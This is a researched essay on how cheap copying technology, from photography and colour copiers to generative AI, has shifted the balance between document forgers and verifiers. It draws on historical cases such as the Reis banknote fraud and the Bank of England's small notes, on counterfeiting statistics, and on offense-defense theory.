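# How cheap copying technology has shifted the balance between forgers and the people who check documents

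## How documents are forged and how they are checked

Document forgery is the making or altering of a document so that it passes as genuine. Forgers target banknotes, cheques, passports, receipts and bank statements because a stranger can use them to obtain things such as goods, credit or entry to a country. The practice is about as old as money. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *A Brief History of Currency Counterfeiting* (2019), people used ivory, bone and stone to imitate cowrie shells, one of the earliest currencies. Photography, offset printing, color copiers, inkjet printers and most recently generative AI have each made copying cheaper. The bodies that issue documents have responded by adding security features, which are properties that are easy to check and hard to copy.

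Here, a forger is anyone who makes or alters a document so that it passes as genuine. A verifier is whoever or whatever decides whether to accept it, such as a shop clerk, a border officer, a bank, an employer or a machine.

A $20 note, a pay stub and a passport each prove something different. The note proves to a shop clerk that the customer can pay, whoever the customer is, and the clerk has a second or two to decide whether to accept it. A pay stub, the slip on which an employer sets out a worker's wages, is evidence to a landlord or lender that an applicant earns what they claim. The landlord has days to study it, but it contains very little to check. NHS Employers, which advises England's health service on hiring, warns that people can easily obtain or forge bank statements and utility bills, and that these have few security features anyone can readily check. The same is true of pay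 stubs. A passport proves to a border officer that its holder is a particular person of a particular nationality. British employers and landlords also ask for it to establish that someone may work or rent a home, according to the National Document Fraud Unit's *Guidance on examining identity documents* (2025).

### Counterfeits, alterations and genuine documents obtained by fraud

A counterfeit is an imitation of a document made without the issuer's authority. An alteration is a change to a genuine document, such as a new name, photo or amount. The crudest example in the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006), a study of threats to the US dollar, is a $10 note with numbers pasted on to make it look like a $100 note. British and EU document examiners use "forgery" only for alterations. The legal definition is broader. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Forgery and Counterfeiting*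 takes it from the Forgery Act 1981, under which a person commits forgery by making a false instrument so that somebody will accept it as genuine. Here, "forgery" has this legal meaning.

A counterfeiter has to reproduce the whole document, so the flaws are in the paper and the print, such as dots where there should be solid lines or a watermark that sits on the surface. Someone who alters a real passport starts with the right paper and printing, so the evidence is confined to the parts they changed. The National Document Fraud Unit tells checkers to look for damage around the photograph, a second layer of laminate, and pages that no longer line up.

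A fraudulently obtained genuine document shows neither kind of trace, because the issuer itself was tricked into producing it. It is usually a passport that someone applied for with false supporting papers. The Council of the European Union's *PRADO Glossary* (2022) lists it under authentic documents, together with impersonation, in which a look-alike presents someone else's real passport.

The most complete example is a banknote fraud that Wigan (2004), in *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis*, traces to 1924, when Artur Alves Reis was in jail in Oporto for embezzlement and illicit arms dealing. Reis realized that he could order Portuguese banknotes instead of imitating them. After his release he forged a contract, on government-stamped paper, in which the Bank of Portugal appeared to authorize a secret issue of notes for Angola, then a Portuguese colony. An associate took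 it to Waterlow & Sons, the London printer that already held the plates for the bank's 500-escudo note. Waterlow asked the bank's governor for specific confirmation, but the request went through the same associate to Reis, who forged the governor's reply.

Waterlow, the official printer, made 580,000 notes from official plates, so no security feature could expose them. A suspicious bank manager sent one to the Bank of Portugal, which replied that it was genuine. Reis spent about 200,000 of them, worth 0.88 percent of Portugal's GDP. He founded a bank with the proceeds and began buying shares in the Bank of Portugal, hoping to take control of it and approve the print run after the fact.

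The scheme ended because of suspicion about Reis's new bank, not about its notes. In November 1925 the newspaper *O Século* began asking how the bank could lend so much without taking deposits. A counterfeiting expert then went through the bank's notes and found duplicate serial numbers. The Bank of Portugal withdrew every 500-escudo note of that design and exchanged both genuine and fraudulent ones. It sued the printer, and CaseMine's case summary, *Waterlow & Sons Ltd v. Banco de Portugal*, gives the House of Lords' final award as £610,392.

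Reis tricked the issuer's printer, not the issuer, and the courts treated the notes as unauthorized, but the distinction made no difference to a person handed one across a counter.

### Four stages, and how to stop a forger at each

Reis still had to get rid of his notes, and before he had his own bank he used freelance currency dealers and deposits at suburban bank branches. Every counterfeiter has this problem, and the National Research Council built its model around it. In that model, counterfeit notes move through four stages (production, stockpiling, passing and circulation), and at each stage someone can prevent them or remove them.

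Issuers protect banknotes mainly by making them hard to reproduce well on ordinary equipment. Governments also try to keep the right paper, inks and presses out of private hands. Makers of color copiers, scanners and image software have added a feature that recognizes protected documents and blocks copying. A study committee thought this feature deterred casual forgers, who make a few fakes with ordinary home or office equipment, but would not stop a determined hacker. It expected security features to do little against a state that counterfeits another state's money, since it can buy the same presses.

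Police work against counterfeiting is most effective when it seizes stockpiled notes, because no one has yet lost money to them. This works against professional forgers, who are trained or organized groups with special equipment, materials and a distribution network, because they print in bulk and have to store the notes somewhere. A casual forger prints a few notes when he wants them, so he has no stockpile to seize.

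A forger makes money when someone accepts a counterfeit note, and that person is usually a cashier. The committee wanted security features that cashiers know about and can check without a magnifying glass, even in poor light or on a worn note. Making people familiar with the features is the hardest part, though 85 percent of the US public recognized those on a redesigned $20 note after an education campaign. Canadian studies found that individuals and businesses caught 78 percent of counterfeits. Machines may do better. Representatives of the industry that sells note-sorting machines told the committee that even cheap ones caught 90 percent of domestic counterfeits.

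Banks catch counterfeit notes in circulation when they come in as deposits, and the Federal Reserve's own readers pick up what the branches miss. Members of the public have little reason to help, because whoever hands in a counterfeit loses its face value and may be questioned by the police. Compensation would give them a reason, but it would create a worse problem by encouraging forgery. Until 1921 Australia's Commonwealth Bank paid the public £4 for a forged £5 note, which, as the Reserve Bank of Australia observes, gave people a reason to forge them.

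The model fits other documents less well. A forger can make a pay stub to order for one applicant, so there is nothing to stockpile, and the stub hardly circulates. It goes to one landlord, who files it, and no bank's machine checks it later. Catching the forgery therefore depends almost entirely on the landlord's check when the applicant hands it over.

### The object, the image and the record

A verifier can examine the physical document, an image or file of it, or the issuer's own record or signature.

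The National Document Fraud Unit teaches employers to check a physical document by feeling for raised ink, holding the page up to a lamp to see the watermark, and tilting it to see certain inks change color. They also learn to put it under ultraviolet light, where ordinary commercial paper glows and security paper stays dull.

A remote check uses a photo, scan or file instead of the physical document, so it loses most of the physical evidence. A single ordinary photograph does not record how the ink feels, how the paper reacts to ultraviolet light, or how a hologram changes when tilted. The checker can still examine the layout and lettering, and whether the dates and numbers agree. A pay stub that payroll software produced as a file never had a physical original to examine.

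A source check means asking the issuer or its database whether a document's contents are true, rather than examining how the document looks. For example, a landlord might telephone a prospective tenant's employer. A digital signature, a code computed with the issuer's secret key, gives some of the same assurance without a call. Modern passports carry one in their chip. According to the Council of the European Union, border authorities use it to confirm that the chip's data came from the right authority and that nobody has changed them. Britain has gone further with immigration status, replacing its residence permit cards with an online record.

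Neither method detects fraud committed before a document is issued. An authority that issues a passport on the basis of false papers will sign the false details and confirm them when asked. A source check also works only if the question reaches the real source. Waterlow in effect made such a check, but its question went to the forger.

### Who can check which feature

Security features on the object itself differ in who is able to check them. The Reconnaissance's *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features* entry sets out a scale that the European Central Bank created and the banknote industry adopted:

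- Level 1 features need only the naked eye of an ordinary member of the public. Watermarks and color-changing inks are examples.
- Level 2 features need a tool or reader, such as an ultraviolet lamp, and serve cashiers, inspectors and the sensors in machines.
- Level 3 features are covert, generally rare chemicals or compounds that only the high-speed machines in cash-processing centers can identify.
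- Level 4 means forensic examination.

A forger will find it hard to copy a feature whose existence is secret, but a shopkeeper cannot check it either. By the time a cash center rejects a note, the shop has usually accepted it and handed over the goods. Features at the upper levels help the currency as a whole, and investigators tracing the source of forgeries, more than they help the person at the till.

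The "Supernotes", very good counterfeit $50 and $100 notes that the US government attributed to North Korea, show how the levels of checking differ. They would fool most cash handlers and some authentication machines, according to the National Research Council, while the Federal Reserve and the Secret Service could still tell them apart from real notes. Yet the first person to detect one was an experienced cash handler who thought the paper felt wrong. Skilled checkers can catch forgeries that others at the same level would miss, but most checkers have little skill. The British guidance *Identification document validation technology* recommends machines for identity documents partly because they can do better than a glance from an untrained employee, though only as one part of the check.

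### How forgery is counted

Central banks usually report counterfeiting in parts per million (ppm). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statistics* page defines this as the number of counterfeits detected for every million banknotes in circulation, and the usual period is a year:

ppm = 1,000,000 × counterfeits detected in the year ÷ genuine notes in circulation

Estimates that the National Research Council collected put the number of counterfeits per million notes at 5 for the US dollar, 65 for the euro, 160 for the British pound and 1,000 for the Canadian dollar. The rate for the old round British £1 coin reached 20,000 to 30,000 per million before its withdrawal in 2017.

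About two-thirds of US currency by value was abroad, where holders often hoard it. A $100 note kept in a safe is still counted as a genuine note every year, so hoarding lowers the dollar's ppm without reducing the risk that a shop receives a counterfeit. The ppm is also an average across denominations, and the rate for the $100 note alone was about 30.

Statistics on counterfeit dollars separate passed notes, which someone accepted before they were detected, from seized notes, which police caught before use. In fiscal year 2005 the Secret Service recorded $56.2 million passed and $14.7 million seized inside the United States, compared with $4.8 million passed and $20.3 million seized abroad. Foreign operations were larger and kept stocks that police could raid, while many domestic forgers printed a few notes at a time. Seizures also depend on how hard the police look. Seizures abroad fell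 from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005, which the committee attributes to the closing of large operations in Colombia and Bulgaria. That is probably right, but less searching would also have reduced seizures.

All these numbers leave out fakes that nobody found. Through most of 1925, a count of detected counterfeits would have missed every one of Reis's notes. The numbers also leave out fakes that people found but did not report. The committee's members agreed that if they ended up with a counterfeit, they would sooner destroy it or keep it as a souvenir than call the authorities. Some retailers avoided buying detection modules for their counting machines so they would not learn about counterfeits their staff had already accepted. When a machine at a shop counter rejects a note, the customer normally gets it back, and no one records it.

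The amount of counterfeit money that is never recovered is hard to know. The Secret Service estimated that the amount in circulation was up to five times what it recovered each year, which would still be well under 0.1 percent of the $720 billion in genuine notes. When fake $10 notes appeared in Australia in 1966, police thought $1 million worth was in circulation, equivalent to several thousand parts per million. By 1974 the authorities had found $119,720, and the Reserve Bank of Australia now considers the police figure too high.

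There is not even a bad count of fake pay stubs, because no central bank collects them. A landlord who spots a fake will probably just turn the applicant down, and one who misses it has nothing to report unless the tenant stops paying rent.

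## Three views on who gains when copying gets cheap

Counts of detected forgeries are too incomplete to show who has gained from cheap copying, and people who deal with forgery for a living disagree. Some think forgers gain, because anyone can now do what used to take training and a printing press. Central banks mostly think issuers catch up. Others, many of them in lending, think the result depends on what the verifier checks, because a document's appearance has become poor evidence while a digital signature or the issuer's own record is as reliable as ever.

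### Forgers gain

For most of the twentieth century, making a good counterfeit banknote took a skilled printer with special equipment and supplies. *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (National Research Council, 1993) explains why this also made forgers easier to catch. A printer had to make a lot of notes to recover the time and money he had put in, and a large print run usually gave the Secret Service enough leads to find him.

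Color copiers and printers removed both limits. In 1985 only two companies sold color copiers, and each machine cost more than $40,000. By 1993 anyone with a personal computer could buy a scanner for a few hundred dollars and a basic color printer for $1,000 or less. Most of the new machines needed "virtually no skill to operate correctly". Forgers could also share a scanned note on a floppy disk, so only one of them had to make a good scan.

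The committee expected people who were not hardened criminals to use this equipment. It compared them to people who taped music at home, which 40 percent of Americans over the age of ten had done in the past year, according to a 1988 survey. The committee admitted that the analogy was far from perfect, since most people taped for their own use, but it showed that many people will break the law if they have a reason, the means and little chance of being caught. In one of the committee's scenarios, an office worker who suddenly needs several hundred dollars stays late to use the color copier and tries the result in a change machine. The machine either accepts the note or quietly returns it, so he risks almost nothing by trying. If it works, he may do it again now and then, with no pattern for the police to follow.

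The committee therefore judged the casual forger to be "the greatest threat to U.S. currency". Professionals make better notes, but their operations involve so many people that the Secret Service can normally track them down. Casual forgers would be so numerous and scattered that finding them would be virtually impossible.

Europol, the EU's police agency, later made the same point about skill, observing in 2014 that counterfeiters had less need for "years of skilled apprenticeship and access to expensive professional printing equipment", as quoted by the Reserve Bank of Australia. Selling online has also hidden the link between the people who make counterfeits and the people who pass them, and two people caught with the same counterfeit may have no connection to each other. In a Chinese case from 2016, wholesalers sold half-made yuan notes online, and the buyers finished them and tried to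 spend them.

Generative AI extends the argument from banknotes to almost any document. Europol's threat assessment *EU SOCTA 2025* (2025) says that generative AI models have "drastically reduced the barriers to entry for digital crimes". According to Biometric Update's *Generative AI lowering barrier to digital crime*, Europol also finds that manipulating applications and documents with AI is becoming more accessible as governments move subsidies and benefits online. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) warns of a widening "velocity gap" between the police and criminals who use AI to work faster and at larger scale.

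The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN (2024), warned banks in November 2024 about fraud that uses AI-made media. It had seen more reports of suspected deepfakes, especially of fraudulent identity documents, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Warns US Banks About AI Deepfake Frauds*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN alert fraud schemes using generative artificial intelligence* (2024) reports the agency's explanation that generative AI gives fraudsters a low-cost tool for getting past banks' identity checks.

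The bluntest view comes from Richard Atkinson, who heads fraud and identity for Australia and New Zealand at Experian, a credit-reporting company that sells fraud checks. Tchetchenian (2026), in *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect*, quotes him as saying that finding AI-made payslips and bank statements by manual review is "nearing on impossible". Atkinson dates the jump in the quality of these fakes to the release of a single image model in November 2025. He may be right, but his claim also gives lenders a reason to buy Experian's fraud checks.

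### Issuers catch up

Central banks acknowledge that copying has become easier. The Reserve Bank of Australia accepts that technology has shortened how long a security feature resists copying, so issuers have to bring out new notes more often. But it claims that issuers can keep up, and describes them and counterfeiters as locked in a "battle of innovation". De La Rue, one of the largest banknote printers, says it produces new designs for around 40 countries a year.

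On this view, cheap tools copy the picture on a note and little else. The 1993 National Research Council committee was alarmed by casual forgers but thought they could be stopped fairly simply. If a note copied so badly that fixing the copy took substantial extra work, someone after quick cash would not bother. Interpol, the international police organization, told the committee in a letter that it rarely came across counterfeits of currencies with sophisticated security features. US notes accounted for 87.6 percent of the counterfeiting cases it was investigating. Most other industrialized countries had recently redesigned their money, and the United States had not. The committee thought the ease of copying dollars might be the main reason for their large share of cases, although it also noted that forgers like the dollar because people accept it everywhere.

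Australia's history gives central banks a good example. In 1921 counterfeit £1 and £5 notes were circulating at a rate of hundreds per million, and by 2019 the counterfeiting rate was about 10 per million. The government's note printer in 1921, Thomas Harrison, dismissed the genuine notes as "glorified jam labels". He wanted a portrait on them, and later series usually had one. After a gang copied the new $10 note in 1966, the government assigned Commonwealth police to work on counterfeiting full-time, and the Reserve Bank sponsored the research that led to polymer banknotes. The gang was caught after a forger's sister-in-law unknowingly spent one of the notes at her corner store, where a shop assistant suspected it, wrote down her license plate and alerted the police.

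When forgers can beat the security features, police respond with raids. In 2006 Colombian, US and Australian investigators raided an operation that had begun copying Australia's polymer notes, and found enough material to make up to A$5 million in counterfeits. Police also raid forgers of passports and identity cards. CEPOL's *EMPACT 2025 results*, a summary of joint EU police work, lists one operation that dismantled four forgery laboratories and seized 4,831 travel and identity documents.

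The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Banknotes & Counterfeit Deterrence* calls society's overall losses from counterfeiting "generally limited" but notes that whoever accepts a counterfeit bears them. The group of 32 central banks and note-printing authorities also developed the copy blocking that manufacturers voluntarily adopted in computers and imaging software.

From 1991 Somalia went two decades without a government, so it had no issuer to catch up with the forgers. People accepted counterfeit shillings even though they could easily tell them from official ones. Counterfeits came to make up 95 percent of the local currency, and a note's value fell to the cost of printing another fake, a few cents.

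These arguments concern banknotes, where one issuer controls the design, can withdraw old series and suffers if the public loses confidence. Pay stubs have many thousands of issuers, so nobody can redesign them all, and an employer loses nothing when a stranger forges one of its stubs to rent an apartment.

### It depends on what the verifier checks

People who handle loan applications reach a different conclusion. In *Fraudsters can now fake a loan estimate with AI, attorney warns* (Sexton, 2026), attorney Peter Idziak argues that verification matters more now that a convincing bank statement takes seconds to make. *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny* (Martin, 2026) quotes two Australian executives, Blake Buchanan of SFG and Christa Malkin of AFG, whose companies work between mortgage brokers and lenders. "The days of a client dropping off a payslip to your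 office are over," says Buchanan. Both want brokers to get the data from its source, with the client's consent, through bank feeds, employment verification services and the tax office's income records.

Buchanan gives an example that needs no AI, in which some would-be fraudsters subscribe to a payroll system and use it to generate payslips. These payslips look right because ordinary payroll software made them, so studying them more closely will not help nearly as much as comparing them with bank statements and tax records.

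AI deepfakes have led Hany Farid to doubt his abilities, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026). Farid is one of the best-known researchers in digital forensics, the examination of images and files for signs of tampering. A landlord looking at a PDF is unlikely to be better than he is at spotting a fake.

Cheap copying does not weaken digital signatures, because a forger whose image model can draw a perfect passport page still does not have the issuer's secret key. It also does not change a bank's own record of an account, however many forged statements are in circulation.

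The other half of this view is displacement, the movement of fraud to a weaker target when one kind becomes harder. Europol describes how this happened in online payments when the EU moved toward two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password. Criminals turned to phishing, tricking people into giving away what they need to log in. Europol calls the prominence of phishing "a direct adaptation" to the new rules and expects human error to remain among the weakest links. The agency's *EU SOCTA 2025* also describes corruption as often crucial in identity and document fraud, which makes sense, since a bribed official can issue a document that passes every check.

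Malkin says data from the source "confirms the numbers are real, not that the story behind them is complete". In what lenders call salary staging, for example, the transactions in an account are real but misleading, so the bank will confirm them. Malkin thinks only careful questioning exposes this.

### The offense-defense balance

These are claims about the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a change in technology helps attackers or defenders more, given what each side spends. The idea comes from the study of war, where one older definition treats the balance as a fixed ratio. If an invader must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that the ratio may change when both sides spend more. They write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the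 attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, and ask how it changes as A and D grow together.

Their simplest example is a border wall. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful.

The same happens with flaws in software. Suppose a program has N flaws and both sides search for them independently, one unit of effort finding one flaw. The attacker can use only those flaws that the defender has not also found. The expected number is

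min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

where min(N, A) is the number of flaws the attacker finds and the rest of the expression is the share the defender missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker does better and better up to the point where each side finds five. After that the defender has found so many that the attacker's haul shrinks, and it reaches zero when the defender has found all ten.

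Missile defense works differently. An attacker fires A missiles at a ship, and the ship fires D interceptors. If each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target, and a missile that gets past has a chance Q of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). When the two sides fire equal numbers, the same fraction of missiles gets through on average, so expected hits rise as both sides fire more. The table uses P = 1/2 and Q = 1.

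| Effort on each side | Usable software flaws, out of 10 | Missiles that hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

The difference is that a defender can in principle find every flaw, but interceptors would probably get in each other's way before they filled the sky. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the pattern in the middle column offensive-then-defensive scaling. They expect it wherever a defender who spends enough can cover every point of attack, and full coverage of a point stops attacks there. They regard much of the progress in AI as, in effect, a large increase in what both sides invest, so it could help attackers at first and defenders later, or help attackers throughout, depending on the kind of conflict.

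They leave phishing, the case on their list closest to document fraud, for future work, but the distinction carries over fairly well. A landlord who judges pay stubs by eye and misses half the fakes resembles their missile case. If he receives twice as many fakes and examines twice as many stubs, he accepts twice as many fakes. A lender that gets every applicant's account records straight from the bank is not affected by how many false statements people can print. Some of those applicants will then try something else, such as staging a salary or applying to another lender that still accepts PDFs.

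All of this assumes that the defender invests in defense. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that lag behind in cybersecurity, calls it a trivial conclusion that an attacker who invests will have the advantage over a defender who does not. Many small landlords probably don't invest in checking documents.

Slayton (2017) argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that any measure of that balance has to count an operation's value as well as its cost to both sides. A forged $20 note brings in $20 at most, but a forged bank statement can secure a mortgage, so it justifies far more effort by the forger and more checking by the lender.

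*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are. These can move in opposite directions. Forgery can become much easier while total losses stay small, in which case Europol and the central banks are both right. The paper argues that assessing which side the balance favors is probably not useful, since the goal is to push it toward defense either way.

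### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to six questions, most of them open to evidence.

- Did forgery rise as copying got cheaper? If forgers gain, counterfeits per million notes should have climbed with each new machine and stayed high. If issuers catch up, the rate should have jumped and then fallen after a redesign. Displacement would mean that some of the fall came back as fraud on other documents, which is awkward to test because hardly anyone counts fake pay stubs.
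- How long do security features last? Central banks accept that the answer is "less long than before". They could keep counterfeiting low and still be paying more each decade to do it.
- Do people check? The Secret Service told the 1993 National Research Council committee that people sometimes accepted "even very poor reproductions" in broad daylight. This is bad for the central banks' case, since a feature does nothing if nobody looks at it. It is also awkward for the committee, because a forger who can pass a bad copy never needed a better copier.
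- Can tools refuse to copy? The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group relies partly on equipment that does. But Europol reports that criminals sell language models on the dark web with the safety filters removed, and an image model that runs on a forger's own computer may be no harder to strip.
- Can anyone still spot an AI-made document? Tchetchenian's interviewee at Experian says manual review is close to useless. Malkin told Martin two months later that altered documents usually fail on detail, with running balances that do not add up or fonts that shift down a page. She may be describing careless forgers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) makes the general point that defenders cannot count on having better tools once a technology nears its performance ceiling. A picture of a bank statement may be close to that ceiling already, because a fake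 that matches a real one in every detail leaves detection software nothing to find.
- Can signatures and records replace appearance? They can for a bank statement, if the bank offers access and the customer consents. A clerk holding a $20 note has no account to look up.

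## Engraved notes, photography and offset printing

Britain's worst outbreak of banknote forgery up to that time began in 1797. Forgers prospered because the Bank of England had started issuing badly made notes to people who had never used paper money. No new copying method caused the outbreak, as forgers still engraved their printing plates by hand.

### The Bank of England's small notes

In February 1797, during a war with France, rumors of an invasion led people to withdraw so much gold from the Bank of England that the government ordered it to stop exchanging notes for gold. To keep money circulating, the Bank issued £1 and £2 notes for the first time. *Prisoners' Letters to the Bank of England, 1781-1827* (London Record Society, 2007), a collection of letters from people jailed over forged notes, describes the new notes as poor in quality and easy to copy or alter. Many people who received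 them could barely read. Dealers in counterfeit coin around Birmingham and in Lancashire set up networks to distribute forgeries, and within weeks victims were bringing huge numbers of them to the Bank's cashiers.

Between January 1812 and April 1818, Bank of England officers stamped "Forged" on 131,331 pieces of paper, about 57 a day. Most forgers were engravers, but the Bank's *Counterfeit and imitation notes* includes a £2 note that a French prisoner of war drew by hand.

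The Bank responded mainly by prosecuting people, more than 2,000 of them from 1797 to 1821. Forging its notes had been a capital crime since 1697, and passing forged ones since 1725. *Managing the Gallows* (McGowen, 2007) explains that most convictions were for passing forged notes because there were seldom witnesses to their making. Critics objected that the Bank was sending petty criminals to the gallows while the major forgers behind them escaped.

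In 1801 the Bank of England's solicitors drafted a law that made possessing forged notes a separate offense, punishable by fourteen years' transportation to Australia. The Bank could then offer to drop the capital charge if a prisoner pleaded guilty to possession. Mary England accepted this offer in 1814 and spent nine months in Newgate prison with her four children, waiting for a ship. The Bank paid her 10s. 6d. a week while she waited. Judges at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, passed 126 death sentences and 565 sentences of transportation for banknote forgery offenses between 1804 and 1834.

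The Bank of England now says that more than 300 people were hanged for counterfeiting between 1797 and 1821. McGowen searched the Bank's archives and found thorough statistics on trials but none on executions, so the figure cannot come from a tally the Bank kept at the time. McGowen thinks the Bank avoided keeping statistics on executions so that nobody could accuse it of deciding who died.

Newspapers regularly complained about the quality of the notes, and inventors proposed about 180 schemes for improving them, including a device made of two plates and a hinge. The Bank made a few improvements in the early years, which reduced forgery for a time, but it resisted a radical redesign. So nobody found out whether a much better note would have stopped the forgers.

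In 1821 the Bank replaced the small notes with gold sovereigns worth £1 each. Over the next nine years courts convicted fewer than 100 people of offenses involving its notes. The Bank also largely stopped prosecuting for possession, bringing only five more cases, in 1826 and 1829, when it again issued small notes. The decline is good evidence that the small notes had caused the outbreak of forgery, but weaker evidence that the forgers gave up crime, since some of the same networks dealt in counterfeit coin and could have gone back to it.

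### Photography and colored ink

Copying a banknote well took a good engraver until photography made that skill unnecessary in the nineteenth century. In 1854 a committee of American bankers asked J.A. Whipple, a well-known photographer, to try copying banknotes. Its report, published in 1856 in the Bankers' Magazine's *The Suppression of Counterfeiting*, concluded that photographic copies could be good enough for the issuing bank to accept them. The committee proposed covering the paper in fine red lettering and printing the note over it in black, which it thought would be "an effectual bar" to photographic copying.

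The idea depended on a weakness of early photographic plates, which responded almost entirely to blue and violet light. Red ink came out as dark as black ink, so a photograph of the committee's note would have shown one tangle of dark lines. Blue ink reflected the light that the plate recorded, so it came out nearly as pale as the paper.

Forgers soon got around colored ink by removing it from a genuine note, photographing the remaining black printing and then reprinting the color separately, according to the Bank of Canada Museum's *It's all there in green and white* (2019). Printers needed a color that would not come off. In 1857 Thomas Sterry Hunt, a chemist teaching at Laval University in Québec, made a green ink from chromium oxide after the president of the Montreal City Bank, whose notes forgers were copying, appealed for help.

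An American bankers' association against counterfeiting had several chemists test the green ink. John Torrey certified that nothing would destroy it without destroying the paper. Wolcott Gibbs removed it by boiling a note in concentrated sulfuric acid, and Charles T. Carney then found a way to remove the green without affecting the rest of the note. In August 1857 the association's executive committee voted unanimously not to recommend the ink.

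Printers used green ink on the "greenbacks", the notes that the US government issued from 1862 to pay for the Civil War. The U.S. Secret Service's *Excerpts from the History of the United States Secret Service* reports that fine printing and green ink were hoped to end counterfeiting but that forgers soon duplicated the notes. It does not explain how they did so. An engraver could print in green as easily as in black, so the forgeries do not prove that the ink failed against photography.

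The Banque de France had more success. In 1862 it changed its notes from black to blue because of photographic forgeries, and the blue notes lasted about 25 years. In May 1888 the bank discovered very faithful imitations of its blue 500-franc note, and the panic that followed in financial circles forced it to stop issuing the note. The Banque de France's *500 francs BDF type 1888 « Bleu et rose »* (2024) describes the replacement, which came out that December. The bank added a pink background with two finely engraved faces, printed the date and signatures in black, and redrew part of the frame to make the forgers' existing plate useless.

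The pink was meant to make the note harder to copy by photography. The Banque de France's *1 000 francs BDF type 1889 « Bleu et rose »* (2024) explains that from 1873 the bank had been adding a second color as bright as the blue, first yellow ocher and later pink. Two inks of equal brightness merge into one gray in a black-and-white photograph, so a forger can't use the photograph to make the separate printing plate that each ink needs.

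Color-sensitive photography removed this protection in principle. In 1873 the German chemist Hermann Vogel discovered that adding dyes to a plate made it respond to green and yellow light too. With such plates and colored filters, a photographer could separate inks by darkening one and lightening another. In explaining the forgeries of 1888, the Banque de France mentions only the steady progress of photography and its growing ease of use, not color-sensitive plates.

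If color-sensitive plates did defeat the pink and blue notes, it took many years. The bank says the pink background on its 50-franc note kept forgers from photographing it for many years, and it went on printing the 500-franc design, with small changes, until 1940. The bank also developed a four-color note, which took nearly fifteen years of research, according to the Banque de France's *100 francs BDF type 1906 « À quatre couleurs »* (2024). The bank changed its defenses in 1862, 1873, 1888 and 1906, at intervals of 11, 15 and 18 years. Four dates are limited evidence, but they do not fit the idea that each feature lasts less time than the one before.

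### Was a third of American money fake?

The U.S. Secret Service says on its website that nearly one-third of all US currency was counterfeit by the end of the Civil War. DocsTeach, a site of historical documents for teachers, gives the same date, but Nigh (2013), in *Follow the money*, a post on a US National Archives blog, says more than a third was counterfeit before the war. WETA's *When the Secret Service Was Only Interested in Money* (2020) gives a range of one-third to one-half for the 1860s, citing the Secret Service's own history for the half and the financial website Investopedia for the third.

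The estimate that about half of all money was fake goes back to William P. Wood, who became the first chief of the Secret Service in 1865. The Secretary of War had told him to go after counterfeiters two years earlier, and his memoirs mention reports from that time that gave this figure. The figure in the Secret Service's history therefore rests on Wood's memory of unconfirmed reports.

Fred Reed, a columnist for *Bank Note Reporter*, is harsher. In a column excerpted in The E-Sylum's *Fred Reed on the Big Lie About Counterfeiting in the U.S* (2011), he traces the one-third claim to Secret Service publications and calls Wood a "self-serving liar" who exaggerated the problem he had inherited to excuse his failure to solve it. Wood did have a motive to exaggerate, but he probably did not invent the number. The historian Stephen Mihm, in Commonplace's *Accept No Imitations*, found that people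 before the war were already guessing that a tenth, a quarter or a half of paper money was fraudulent, a range that suggests nobody had counted.

The figure of one third may have a separate origin. The U.S. Secret Service's *Advanced Technologies in Counterfeiting* reports that about 1,600 state banks were printing their own notes, and that there were 7,000 varieties of genuine notes and 4,000 of counterfeits, which makes 36 percent of the varieties counterfeit. Someone could easily have turned "a third of the kinds of note" into "a third of the notes". This is only a guess, but it would explain why the Secret Service's number is lower than Wood's. A bank might print many thousands of notes of one variety and a forger only a few hundred, so the share of varieties is a poor guide to the share of money.

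Counterfeits reached only 2 to 3 percent of old British £1 coins, an extreme case by modern standards. A counterfeit share of one third is possible, as Somalia later showed, but there is no good evidence for that figure here and historians should stop repeating it.

Counterfeits were common. According to an 1862 estimate, there were 5,902 kinds of bogus note, and forgers had left alone only 100 of 1,300 banknote issues. Instead of copying real notes, some forgers made up notes from banks that did not exist. Shopkeepers consulted printed guides called counterfeit detectors, but people often took notes without looking them up. In 1846 the *Alexandria Gazette* told of a clerk named Ike who changed a stranger's $10 note and then learned that it was counterfeit. He gave it, along with a $10 gold coin, to the next man who wanted change for a $20 note. When he took the $20 note to the bank, it was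 listed in the detector there as a well-known counterfeit.

By 1860 the United States had 1,562 banks of issue, and Mihm attributes the counterfeiting problem to the diversity of their notes, since nobody could remember what thousands of designs should look like. Photography was not the main cause. The government replaced these notes with a uniform currency and set up the Secret Service in July 1865 to protect it. The new agency arrested about 200 counterfeiters a year at first, and by the early twentieth century it had largely eliminated counterfeiting.

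### Offset printing and the Times Bakery notes

Offset printing made photographic copying much easier in bulk. An offset press transfers ink from a flat plate to a rubber-covered roller and from there to the paper. Printers make the plate photographically instead of engraving it. But a forger still needed heavy machinery, suitable ink and paper, and expertly made plates, which the American Numismatic Society's *How It Is Made, How It Moves* describes as a serious financial investment. Offset therefore made forgery cheaper for people who knew printing but did little to help anyone else.

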